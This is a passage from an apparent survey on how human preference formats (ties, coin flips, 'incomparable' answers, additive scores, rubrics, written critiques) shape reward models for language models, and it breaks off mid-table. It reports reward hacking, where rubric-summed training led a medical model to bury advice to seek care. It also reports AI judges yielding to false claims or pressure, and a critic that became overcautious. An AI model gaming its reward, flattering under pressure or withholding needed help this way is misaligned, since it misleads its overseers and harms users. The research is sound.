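None of these tests involved a real conflict of values. The tied options in *RENEW* were exactly equal on a single measure of error, and those in the translation test were nearly equal on a single score. In both tie models, a tie is most likely when the two rewards are equal. If an evaluator presses "tie" because one answer is more accurate and the other is warmer, training will still move their rewards closer together.

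### When people may decline to choose

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) shows how much it can matter whether people are allowed not to choose. In each of 15 cases, participants read about two patients who needed the same kidney and decided who should get it, based on age, drinking habits and number of dependants. One group of 60 had to pick a patient. Another group of 62 could also flip a coin, and did so in 275 of 930 answers (about 30%).

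| Group and treatment of coin flips | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 83.4% |
| Allowed to flip, coin flips dropped | 88.7% |
| Allowed to flip, coin flips counted as half votes | 77.3% |

Neither treatment reproduced the forced choices, and both differences were statistically significant. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the people who would have flipped a coin chose the more popular patient when they had to decide. Many of them therefore leaned one way but still preferred not to choose.

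In one case, two patients who needed a kidney were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but most preferred to flip a coin when given the option. The patients could be compared, since one was at least as good a candidate in every respect, but people may have thought it unfair to let such a small difference decide who got a kidney. A reward model trained on the forced choices would give the extra drink a lot of weight.

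In a larger study, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models to the answers of 106 people who had flipped a coin at least once. A model in which people decline to choose when the patients are close in value fitted best for 29 of them, and one in which people decline when both patients are deserving fitted best for 22. A model in which people decline unless one patient is better on every quality fitted best for nobody. This is evidence against conflict as the main reason for declining here, though the last model represents conflict crudely because it allows no trade-offs.

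AI judges may rarely use such a button. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), language models given similar cases chose the coin flip far less often than people did. Replacing the coin flip with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old.

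Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on people's answers. The models began to give indecisive answers, but over 60% of these came in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed over 75% of the cases where the person had been indecisive. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because each case recorded one person's answer and people differ in when they flip a coin.

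### An "incomparable" button

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats a refusal to choose as information about a conflict between qualities. Evaluators can answer that the first option is better, that the second is better, that they are equal, or that they are incomparable. Training then infers a separate reward for each quality of each option.

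With two qualities, let x be how much better A is than B on the first, and y how much better it is on the second. A negative number means that A is worse. Each answer gets a score:

- A is better: (x + y) / 2
- B is better: −(x + y) / 2
- Equal: α
- Incomparable: γ|x − y| / √2 + β

The probability of each answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four scores. The constants α and β set how readily the evaluator gives the last two answers, and γ sets how much a conflict counts. If α is 0.5, β is 0 and γ is 0.5, the model predicts the following.

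| x | y | A better | B better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| 3 | 3 | 88% | 0% | 7% | 4% |
| 3 | −3 | 8% | 8% | 14% | 70% |
| 8 | −1 | 56% | 0% | 3% | 41% |

A Bradley-Terry reward that added the two qualities would have a gap of zero in both the first and third rows, but the answers here distinguish the two rows. The model also allows trade-offs, as in the last row, where a large advantage on one quality can outweigh a small loss on the other. This matters because two options can each be better in some respect without the choice being hard, as in Wang's example of preventing the Holocaust or having a piece of cake. With a single quality and no "incomparable" answers, the formula reduces to Davidson's tie model. Without ties as well, it reduces to Bradley-Terry.

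The extra information makes training harder. An "incomparable" label doesn't show which response was better on which quality, so opposite explanations fit equally well and training can settle on a poor solution. Drago and colleagues prove that this problem arises for every model meeting their basic requirements, because the loss function isn't guaranteed to have a single minimum. They give a way around the problem for two qualities but not for three.

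Even with a perfect fit, developers can learn the sum of the qualities from the answers, but with two qualities they can't tell which is accuracy and which is warmth. With three or more, infinitely many combinations fit equally well. The method also requires developers to know in advance how many qualities there are, and it assumes that evaluators press "incomparable" because the qualities conflict, rather than because the question was unclear. Drago and colleagues illustrate their theory in a simulated grid world, so it is not yet known whether people would use the button this way for chatbot responses.

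### One response all the same

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, see the assumption of completeness as part of a larger mistake, treating preferences as the basic material of human values. They argue that people build preferences from reasons, by judging options on separate values and weighing those values against each other where they can. Sometimes the weighing gives no answer, as when someone must choose between a democracy where they risk poverty and a rich country without political freedom. They suggest representing such cases with several rewards, or with a range instead of a single number. They would limit reward learning to narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values on one scale, and otherwise train an AI to meet standards that the people affected have agreed on for its role. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*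 (2026) builds on this critique.

A chatbot has to send one response, but it doesn't need complete preferences to do so. If neither A nor C is better, it can send either one without giving the user a worse answer. Wang distinguishes this kind of arbitrary picking from resolving a choice through deliberation. Picking seems fine for a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, but wrong for the student in Jean-Paul Sartre's example, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother.

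Reinforcement learning, however, turns a small lean among evaluators into a policy instead of picking arbitrarily each time. If 51% of them click on A, the cold, accurate answer, a language model trained only to maximise reward will give every user that kind of answer, even though the evaluators might have preferred not to choose.

Wang describes an alternative from research on liver transplants. Researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules, identified those that were worse than another rule in some way and better in none, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. A developer could similarly rule out responses that another response beats on every quality, then choose among the rest by following a written policy or asking the user whether they want reassurance or detail. The method of Drago and colleagues also leaves a final choice to the developer, because it produces a range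 of trained policies suited to different weightings of the qualities.

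## Scoring qualities separately and adding them up

An evaluator who can't choose between the accurate answer A and the warm answer C may still find it easy to score each one for accuracy and for warmth. Some formats ask only for these separate scores, and the developers combine them afterwards, usually with a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + ...

When the scores are added, their weights set how many points of warmth make up for a lost point of accuracy. Adding the scores also assumes that the qualities are separable, meaning that a point of warmth adds the same amount to the reward however accurate the answer is.

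### The answer that no weights can put first

Suppose answer A scores 8 for accuracy and 2 for warmth, B scores 7 and 5, and C scores 6 and 8. B is exactly halfway between A and C on both qualities, so with any weights its reward is the average of theirs. The average of two numbers can't exceed both, so B, the compromise, never comes first on its own. C wins if accuracy counts less than three times as much as warmth, and A wins if it counts more. At exactly three to one, all three answers get 26 points. If a developer gradually raises the weight on accuracy, the answer with the highest reward will therefore switch from C, the warmest, directly to A, the coldest.

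Many people would choose the compromise. Someone might value warmth only when accuracy is at least 7, because a friendly tone does little good in an unreliable answer. The table compares this person's rule with others.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy + warmth | 10 | 12 | 14 | C |
| 4 × accuracy + warmth | 34 | 33 | 32 | A |
| Accuracy, plus warmth if accuracy is at least 7 | 10 | 12 | 6 | B |
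| The lower of the two scores | 2 | 5 | 6 | C |
| Warmth, but no answer below 7 for accuracy | 2 | 5 | – | B |

The minimum rule, in the fourth row, favours answers without a serious weakness. It makes sense only if a 6 for accuracy is as bad as a 6 for warmth. A hard limit avoids that comparison, but the developer has to decide where to set it. A would win with a limit of 8, and C with a limit of 6.

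### What a sum requires

A more general kind of sum gives each quality its own curve:

value = v₁(accuracy) + v₂(warmth) + v₃(length) + ...

Here v₁ could rise steeply up to 7 and slowly after that. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, explain when such an additive value function exists, drawing on work by Debreu in 1960 and a 1976 book by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. With three or more qualities, and apart from technical assumptions, it exists if and only if the qualities are mutually preferentially independent. To test this, divide the qualities into two groups in any way. Let x and y be two sets of scores for one group, and z and z′ two sets of scores for the other. Then

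if (y, z) is at least as good as (x, z), then (y, z′) is at least as good as (x, z′)

Adding up separate scores requires that trade-offs among some qualities not depend on how much of the other qualities a reply has. An evaluator breaks this condition if they would give up warmth for accuracy in a reply that names a dose, but not in one that offers only general reassurance.

With only two qualities, as in the running example, independence is not enough to guarantee that scores can be added up. David Krantz and colleagues, in their 1971 textbook on measurement, also use the Thomsen condition. Suppose that accuracy 8 with warmth 4 is as good as 7 with 6, and that 7 with 3 is as good as 5 with 4. The condition then requires 8 with 3 to be as good as 5 with 6. Additive scores always meet this requirement, because each comparison is an equation between two sums, and adding the two equations and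 cancelling the shared terms gives the third. Gonzales, in a paper on additive utility, gives an example in which independence holds but the Thomsen condition fails.

The choice of B alone is consistent with all these conditions, because curves can put B first. For example, if the developer takes the square root of each score and weights accuracy at 0.8 and warmth at 0.2, B gets 2.56, A 2.55 and C 2.53. But no curves can reproduce the rule of the person who ignores warmth when accuracy is below 7. Extra warmth matters to that person at an accuracy of 8 but not at 6, which violates independence.

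### Scores given one at a time

Even when an additive value function exists, asking about each quality separately may not reveal it. Suppose an evaluator values an answer at its accuracy multiplied by its warmth. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an additive function exists. If we ask which accuracy is halfway between 2 and 8, the evaluator will naturally say 5. But in the additive function the halfway point is 4, because going from 2 to 4 and going from 4 to 8 each double the answer's value.

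Adding the scores can rank answers wrongly for an evaluator who values each answer at the product of its scores. To this evaluator, an answer with 9 for accuracy and 3 for warmth is worth 27, and one with 5 for accuracy and 6 for warmth is worth 30. Adding the scores puts the first answer ahead by 12 to 11.

Smith and Dyer make the same point with an example about health, length of life and income. They conclude that scoring qualities one at a time requires further assumptions about strength of preference, chiefly that the size of an improvement in one quality doesn't depend on the others. Many published applications rely on these assumptions without mentioning them. Some economists doubt that strength of preference means anything, since no choice corresponds to it, but developers who add up separate scores rely on the idea.

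### Reward models with several outputs

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) started from the difficulty of comparing two long answers that contain different faults. Its annotators marked where each fault occurred. Separate reward models then scored irrelevant text, factual errors and missing information, and the training reward was a weighted sum of these scores, with the same fixed weights for every prompt.

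Fixed weights are a poor fit for a chatbot that answers all kinds of questions. Safety should count for a lot when a prompt could lead to a dangerous reply and for little when a user wants help with algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model that sets the weights separately for each prompt. ArmoRM predicts 19 scores for a response, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network takes only the prompt as input and produces 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores.

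ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for a Bradley-Terry model built on the same Llama 3 8B. It gained most on difficult chat comparisons and reasoning, and did slightly worse on easy chat comparisons. The result doesn't show how much the changing weights helped, because the paper's comparison had no version with fixed weights and ArmoRM also learned from additional ratings.

ArmoRM still computes a weighted sum for any one prompt, so it can't rank B strictly first either. It also can't represent a cycle, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* points out.

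Extra scores don't always improve a reward model. In the HelpSteer2 tests by Wang and colleagues, a different team, the regression model that learned only helpfulness scored 93.0 on RewardBench, while one that learned all five ratings scored 92.4. The developers also didn't have to choose weights for the simpler model. But helpfulness was close to an overall verdict in that dataset, since the difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the annotators' overall preference.

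### A limit on harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) replaced the fixed weight between helpfulness and harmlessness with a limit on harm. Annotators ranked responses on each quality separately and also labelled every response safe or unsafe. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings and safety labels. The labels push the cost above zero for unsafe responses and below zero for safe ones, so zero marks the boundary between them, whereas the zero point of an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary.

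Ideally, the language model would maximise reward while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. That is hard to guarantee, so Safe RLHF limits only the average cost. Training maximises

average reward − λ × (average cost + d)

where d is a safety margin. The weight λ rises while the average is over the limit and falls when it is under. At any moment this is a weighted sum with the same weight for all prompts, but the weight moves during training.

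A limit on an average is much weaker than a limit on each answer. In the running example, suppose a developer wants the warmest answers with an average accuracy of at least 7. A model that always gives B meets the limit, with an average warmth of 5. A model that gives A half the time and C the other half has the same averages, but half its answers score below 7 for accuracy. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines a response as safe only if its own cost is zero or less, and a limit on the average cost can't ensure this for every response. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), later methods replace the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

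Dai and colleagues compared their moving weight with seven fixed ones, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but GPT-4 still judged them worse than Safe RLHF's. In principle, a fixed weight equal to the final λ would favour the same responses. The advantage may therefore come from finding a good weight automatically, or from changing it during training, rather than from using something other than a weighted sum.

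### A checklist for every prompt

Since 2025 many developers have used rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model with access to a reference answer writes 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and labels each one. For every prompt, an essential criterion is worth 1 point, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a listed pitfall is worth 0.9. An AI judge checks each criterion, and the reward is the points earned divided by the points available.

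With these values, meeting four optional criteria earns 1.2 points, which more than makes up for missing an essential one. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole list and asking for one score from 1 to 10. This worked best overall on their medical and science tests, although they note that a weighted sum is easier to interpret and control.

The weights also don't fully determine how much each criterion counts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges whose score for a criterion is the log-odds of answering "yes" rather than "no". Suppose a judge typically gives +15 or −15 for a criterion about format, and +3 or −3 for one about tact. Meeting the format criterion then raises the total by 30 points and meeting the tact criterion raises it by 6, so format has five times the influence when the weights are equal.

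The obvious correction is to rescale every criterion so that meeting it adds the same amount. When Fan and colleagues did this for one judge, using the true labels, it ranked 70.3% of response groups entirely correctly, down from 75.3%, partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies the noise around it. Limiting extreme scores worked better. However, the "correct" ranking in these tests was based only on how many criteria each response met, so the tests can't show whether criteria should be added up at all.

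### When points for extras replace the important advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the effect of changing how criteria are combined while keeping the criteria the same. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to answer medical questions, and an AI judge scored its answers on two measures. Coverage was the score on detailed checklists like those used in training. Appropriateness was the score on separate criteria that physicians had written about the main decision in each case.

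| Method of combining the same criteria | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups that earn points only if every criterion holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the reply shouldn't bury the advice to seek care.

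The researchers found the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers and recalculating the rewards. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation subtracted only 0.9. A reply could therefore gain reward by dropping its most important recommendation and mentioning a few more medical terms.

Making the trained model's answers 42% shorter left appropriateness almost unchanged, so length alone didn't explain the result. Changing the criteria's weights didn't help either. Grouping the criteria or asking for one overall score recovered a third or more of the loss, which is good evidence that adding up the scores caused part of it. But neither brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. Group scores are still added together, so a model can still make up for failing one group of criteria by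 satisfying another.

The effect also varied by subject. Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered little of the loss, and the criteria also needed rewriting.

### Strict rules often do worse than a sum

One way to address these failures is to withhold the reward when something essential is missing. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives a response zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *V-Rubrics* (2026), on questions about images, withholds credit when a response makes a listed mistake.

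Direct comparisons give discouraging results for such rules. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, trained three language models with several rules and tested each on six benchmarks. The table shows the average scores.

| Rule | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto if a response breaks a hard rule | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Emphasis on the lowest score | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
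| Sum with equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Sum with weights that shift during training | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |

The equal-weight sum beat both strict rules in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark. In the last row, the score for any one set of responses is still a sum, but each criterion's weight shrinks as the model gets better at it. A criterion that good responses already meet 90% of the way keeps 1% of its original weight before rescaling, and one at 50% keeps 25%.

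Strict rules probably do worse partly because they give the model less to learn from. Training compares several responses to the same prompt, and if all of them fail an essential criterion, they all get zero. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, merging every criterion into a single all-or-nothing test gave every response in a group the same reward in about two thirds of groups. Judges also make mistakes, and under a veto one mistake can reduce the whole reward to zero.

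A gentler rule can keep the dependence between criteria without these drawbacks. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, record which criteria depend on which. For example, a response should get little credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. If p is the judge's probability that the response uses evidence and q is the probability that its facts are right, the adjusted probability is

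p × (q + (1 − q) × k)

The constant k is the share of credit a response keeps when its facts are wrong. With p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and k = 0.2, the adjusted probability is about 0.25, so the response earns about 25% of the points for using evidence instead of 90%. Setting k to 1 gives an ordinary sum, while setting it to 0 gives no credit for using evidence when the facts are certainly wrong.

With Qwen2.5 7B, this method averaged 72.6 on three benchmarks, compared with 66.4 for the ordinary sum and 64.0 for a strict version that removes dependent credit. The pattern was the same with a Llama model. This paper and *Focal Reward* both found that a strict rule did worse than a sum, but neither measured appropriateness with the physicians' separate criteria, on which the sum had failed badly. The strict rules might do better on that test.

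### How people score and combine qualities

Adding up scores works best when each score measures only its own quality. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike found that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character correlated more strongly than seemed plausible. He called this a halo, because a general impression of a person appeared to influence every rating. In a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, students watched an interview with a teacher who acted either warm or cold. Those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent more appealing, though his accent was the same in both. They didn't realise that his warmth had influenced them.

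A halo of this kind could let a response meet a minimum accuracy score that it would otherwise miss. If C's friendly tone raises its accuracy score from 6 to 7, C meets a minimum of 7 and, with a warmth score of 8, beats B. Warmth has then counted in both scores, even though the evaluator gave them separately.

In public datasets, scores for different qualities are often correlated. The ArmoRM paper reports that most of its 19 scores were highly correlated with verbosity. ArmoRM's developers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others until the correlation disappeared. This removes a bias towards length, but it can also penalise answers that are longer because they are more complete. Correlation alone doesn't prove a halo effect, since a careful writer may produce answers that are both correct and clear. Some qualities aren't correlated. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a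 dataset for safety training, the helpfulness reward had no significant correlation with whether a response was safe.

Simple sums can nevertheless predict very well. In a 1979 paper on "improper linear models", the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed cases where equal weights did better than human judges with the same information. In one, judges' predictions of students' grades had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, while an equally weighted sum reached 0.60. Sums do well when a higher score on each quality generally means a better outcome, even if the exact relationship is more complicated. They also apply the same weights to every case, while people apply their own weights inconsistently.

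Dawes included an experiment in which the true values weren't additive. Each object had three features, scored from 1 to 6, and its value was the sum of the products of each pair of features. The sum of the three scores still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values.

This is a strong argument for using sums to predict, but a weaker one for using them in training. An object with features of 6, 6 and 1 has the same sum, 13, as one with features of 5, 4 and 4, though their true values are 48 and 56. Such errors matter little on average, but training a language model to maximise the sum will favour whichever way of reaching a high total is easiest, and that may be to score high on some qualities and low on others. The outcomes Dawes predicted also didn't change in response to the formula, as a model's outputs do in training.

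People don't always add up qualities, either. Weaver and Garcia (2018), in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, had law professors judge candidates for academic jobs. Adding some mid-ranking publications to a CV with a top one lowered the candidate's rating when the professors saw that CV alone, but raised it when they saw two CVs side by side. They seemed to average the publications when judging one CV and add them when comparing two. A checklist that gives points for every extra item also adds, but most users see only one reply, and mediocre additions may make it worse for them.

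### Asking for one overall verdict

When a developer asks which response is better overall, the evaluator decides how much each quality matters, and the developer can't tell from the answer what weights the evaluator used. Two evaluators can agree that response A is more accurate and response C is warmer but still disagree about which is better.

The annotators for *Safe RLHF* agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% on overall preference. This may be because people weigh the two qualities differently, though an overall question may also just be harder to answer. Separate questions make such differences easier to see and leave the developer to decide how to combine the answers.

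Statistical methods can recover some of the hidden weighting. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out that two options usually differ in so many ways that one choice can't show which difference mattered. They had a language model suggest reasons for choosing each option and condense them into a short list of named qualities. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, predictions improved when the preference model concentrated on these qualities. Predictions improved further when people could correct statements about what their choices meant, which is a simple use of written reasons.

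Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't run that experiment on chatbot responses, where a short list of qualities was harder to find. Fifteen named qualities captured only about 6% of the variation between responses, as a language model represents them, compared with 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Much of the remaining variation may not matter to anyone. But a developer who adds up scores for five or ten qualities gives no weight to anything else, while someone asked for an overall verdict can still react to a quality that isn't on the list.

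## Written critiques

An evaluator who reads a reply about ibuprofen might write, "The dose is right, but the reply sounds impatient and doesn't mention blood pressure tablets." A click or a score can't record all of that. Older papers on reinforcement learning also use "critique" for a teacher's one-click verdict that an action was good or bad, which is closer to a thumbs-up button than to a written statement.

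Evaluators can write whatever they like in a critique, but training on critiques still assumes that they know what caused their judgment. It also assumes that a fault lies in a particular part of the response. This is true of a missing warning but not always of a cold tone, which can come from every sentence at once. A third assumption is that fixing the fault improves the whole response, though adding a warning may make a short reply too long. Finally, training on critiques assumes that any fault the evaluator doesn't mention is absent or unimportant.

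That last assumption is implausible for real data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) asked annotators to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words. The responses they compared averaged about 1,700 characters, and the word limit left room for only one or two points, so annotators had to leave out the rest.

### Rewriting the response

The most direct way to use a critique is to have the language model rewrite its response to fix the fault, then train it to give the rewritten version straight away. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early example, Imitation Learning from Language Feedback.

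Training a model on revised responses needs no reward model, but developers usually add one later. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own responses according to written principles, then trains on the revisions. In a second stage, an AI judge compares pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from the judge's choices. This stage reintroduces the assumptions of pairwise comparison, including the single scale.

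Developers can also train the critic by rewarding it when the revised answer is better. *Critique-RL* (2025) tried this on school mathematics problems with a small model. The critic became too cautious and encouraged the answering model to leave its answers alone, perhaps because a mistaken complaint can spoil a correct answer. If a critic trained this way finds no fault in an answer, that is weak evidence that the answer has none.

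### Turning a critique into a number

Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, turn critiques into scores without training a reward model. Their method has five steps:

1. A judge reads a response and writes one or two sentences about what it leaves out.
2. An embedding model converts the response and the critique into two lists of numbers, u and v. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
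3. The score is the cosine of the angle between the lists, (u · v) / (|u| × |v|), which ranges from −1 to 1.
4. If the judge reports nothing missing, the response gets a perfect score of 1.
5. The highest-scoring response to each prompt becomes the chosen one, and the language model trains on the resulting pairs.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the response is (4, 3) and the critique is (3, 4), both vectors have length 5 and the score is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. A critique of (0, 5) would score 15 / 25 = 0.6.

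Stranges and Yang reason that a critique listing a lot of missing content will point in a different direction from the response. But cosine similarity measures whether two texts are about the same thing, not how serious an omission is. A reply about ibuprofen would probably score well against the complaint "It doesn't warn that ibuprofen can interfere with blood pressure tablets", despite the dangerous omission, because both texts are about ibuprofen. A complaint that the reply lacks a friendly greeting has less in common with the reply and would probably produce a lower score.

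One of the paper's examples shows the problem. The prompt asked for a sea snake that can stay in fire, which no snake can do. One response named a species and claimed that its skin secretions protect it, while the other only named a snake. The judge's critique asked for more detail about the secretions, and the wording it shared with the first response helped that invented explanation score 8.78 out of 10, compared with 5.68 for the bare name.

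Stranges and Yang compared the method with ordinary ratings from 1 to 10, using the same judge for both the ratings and the critiques. Ratings tied in 42.8% of pairs and the new scores in only 2.0%, but random decimals would hardly ever tie either. In one pair with tied ratings, the new scores were 7.42 and 7.58, and such a small gap probably doesn't mean anything.

They then trained Llama 3 8B with each method. GPT-4o mini compared the trained models' answers to 1,000 prompts with the original model's.

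| How training picked the better response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 49.9% |
| Ratings from 1 to 10 | 50.1% |
| What Is Missing, with a judge that changed during training | 51.3% |
| What Is Missing, with a fixed judge | 52.0% |

The differences were not statistically significant, and the study had no human judges. But the method produces critiques that developers can inspect. In one case the judge's whole critique was "wim", the method's abbreviation, and the response got a low score as a result. Someone reading the critiques would catch that error, which would not be visible from the rating alone.

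The last step of the method discards both the critique and the score. The model is then trained on the resulting pairs with Direct Preference Optimization, which again relies on the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Whether people know their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson also asked people to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. They explained their choices by citing differences in quality that didn't exist, and nobody mentioned position.

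In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often gave confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made, an effect called choice blindness.

Giving reasons can also change the choice. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler argue that people settle on reasons that are easy to put into words, then adjust their preferences to match.

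Annotators who have to justify their choices might give too much weight to whatever is easiest to describe. Many dataset designers instead expect that writing a justification makes people read more carefully. Both effects could occur. An annotator who has to explain a choice may be more likely to check the ibuprofen dose in a reply, but less likely to trust a correct impression that the reply is cold.

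### "Aligning to Illusions"

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran three experiments to test choice blindness in preference labelling. In the first, 50 online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After some of the choices, a new page showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected.

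People reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Wu sorted the justifications by which response they described.

| Justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Says that this is the wrong response | 18 | 9% |
| Describes the response the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Describes the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to tell ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |

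One worker had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page showed a rival answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

Only 21% of the justifications clearly adopted the swapped response, though, and a larger share matched the original choice. Some workers may also have noticed without objecting. In total, 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who had reported none of their four swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that this makes no difference to training, because a platform records only the answer. But a normal platform doesn't swap responses, and it has already recorded the click when it asks for a reason. The experiment therefore shows that a plausible justification is poor evidence that someone made a particular choice. It didn't measure how many labels are wrong,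 so the 91% figure is not an error rate for labels.

The second experiment tested 15 AI judges on 200 pairs. Each judge chose a response and explained why, and the next message calmly thanked it for preferring the other one. Nine judges accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. Wu then removed the explanations, leaving only the judge's choice in the conversation. Acceptance rose significantly for four judges. The rise from near zero to over 50% described in the paper's abstract occurred in only one judge, DeepSeek-R1, which went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges almost always caught the error with or without an explanation.

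These judges could reread the conversation, so the test measures something different from a person's memory of a choice. They did much worse under pressure. When a message described their choice correctly but called the other response much better and asked them to reconsider, the median judge gave in 91.4% of the time. That is a more serious problem for a developer who questions a judge about its verdicts. All 15 models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

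In the third experiment, Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset after swapping some of the chosen and rejected labels at random. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average reward gap halved when 16% of labels were wrong, and for one with 2 billion, it halved at 33%. Accuracy hardly changed at first. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

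This largely follows from the Bradley-Terry formula, though Wu treats it as a hidden failure. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 20% of the labels are swapped at random, A's share falls to 62% and the reward gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49. Random swaps preserve every majority as long as fewer than half the labels are swapped, so with enough data the ranking stays the same. Swaps did much more damage in the pairs that were hardest to tell apart. With 30% of labels swapped, the smaller model changed its preference on 40% of test pairs when the swaps were in those pairs, and on 23% when they were in the clearest ones.

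Finally, the reward models picked the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, even though the model trained on those labels gave its picks higher scores as the number of responses grew. A developer who looked only at those scores would think selection was working. However, these swaps were artificial, and the first experiment gives no reason to expect error rates near 50%.

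### Reward models trained with and without critiques

Written critiques may be useful even if people can't reliably say why they preferred a response, because a critique can be accurate without explaining the choice. Someone who points out that a reply exceeds the user's word limit has identified a real fault, even if they chose the other reply for a different reason.

Generative reward models, which write an assessment before giving a verdict, can learn from such reasons. Usually they learn only from whether the verdict matches the human choice, and with two responses they can guess correctly half the time. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a 100-character limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the same response as the human expert, who had listed four points, including that the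 losing response exceeded the limit and never named the product. o3 found three of these points, while o3-mini found none and credited the winning response for its emoji and for a heading that said "Under 100 Characters", without counting the characters.

Training on choices alone can make a model more likely to reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. In *R-Align* (2026), it raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that rested on the wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern, although an AI model had written the reasons they treated as correct.

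Three papers from 2026 used human critiques from HelpSteer3 to reward good reasons as well as correct verdicts. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model according to how closely its main points matched the annotator's. The table compares each method with training the same starting model on choices alone.

| Source | Starting model | Test | Choices only | With critiques |
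|---|---|---|---|---|
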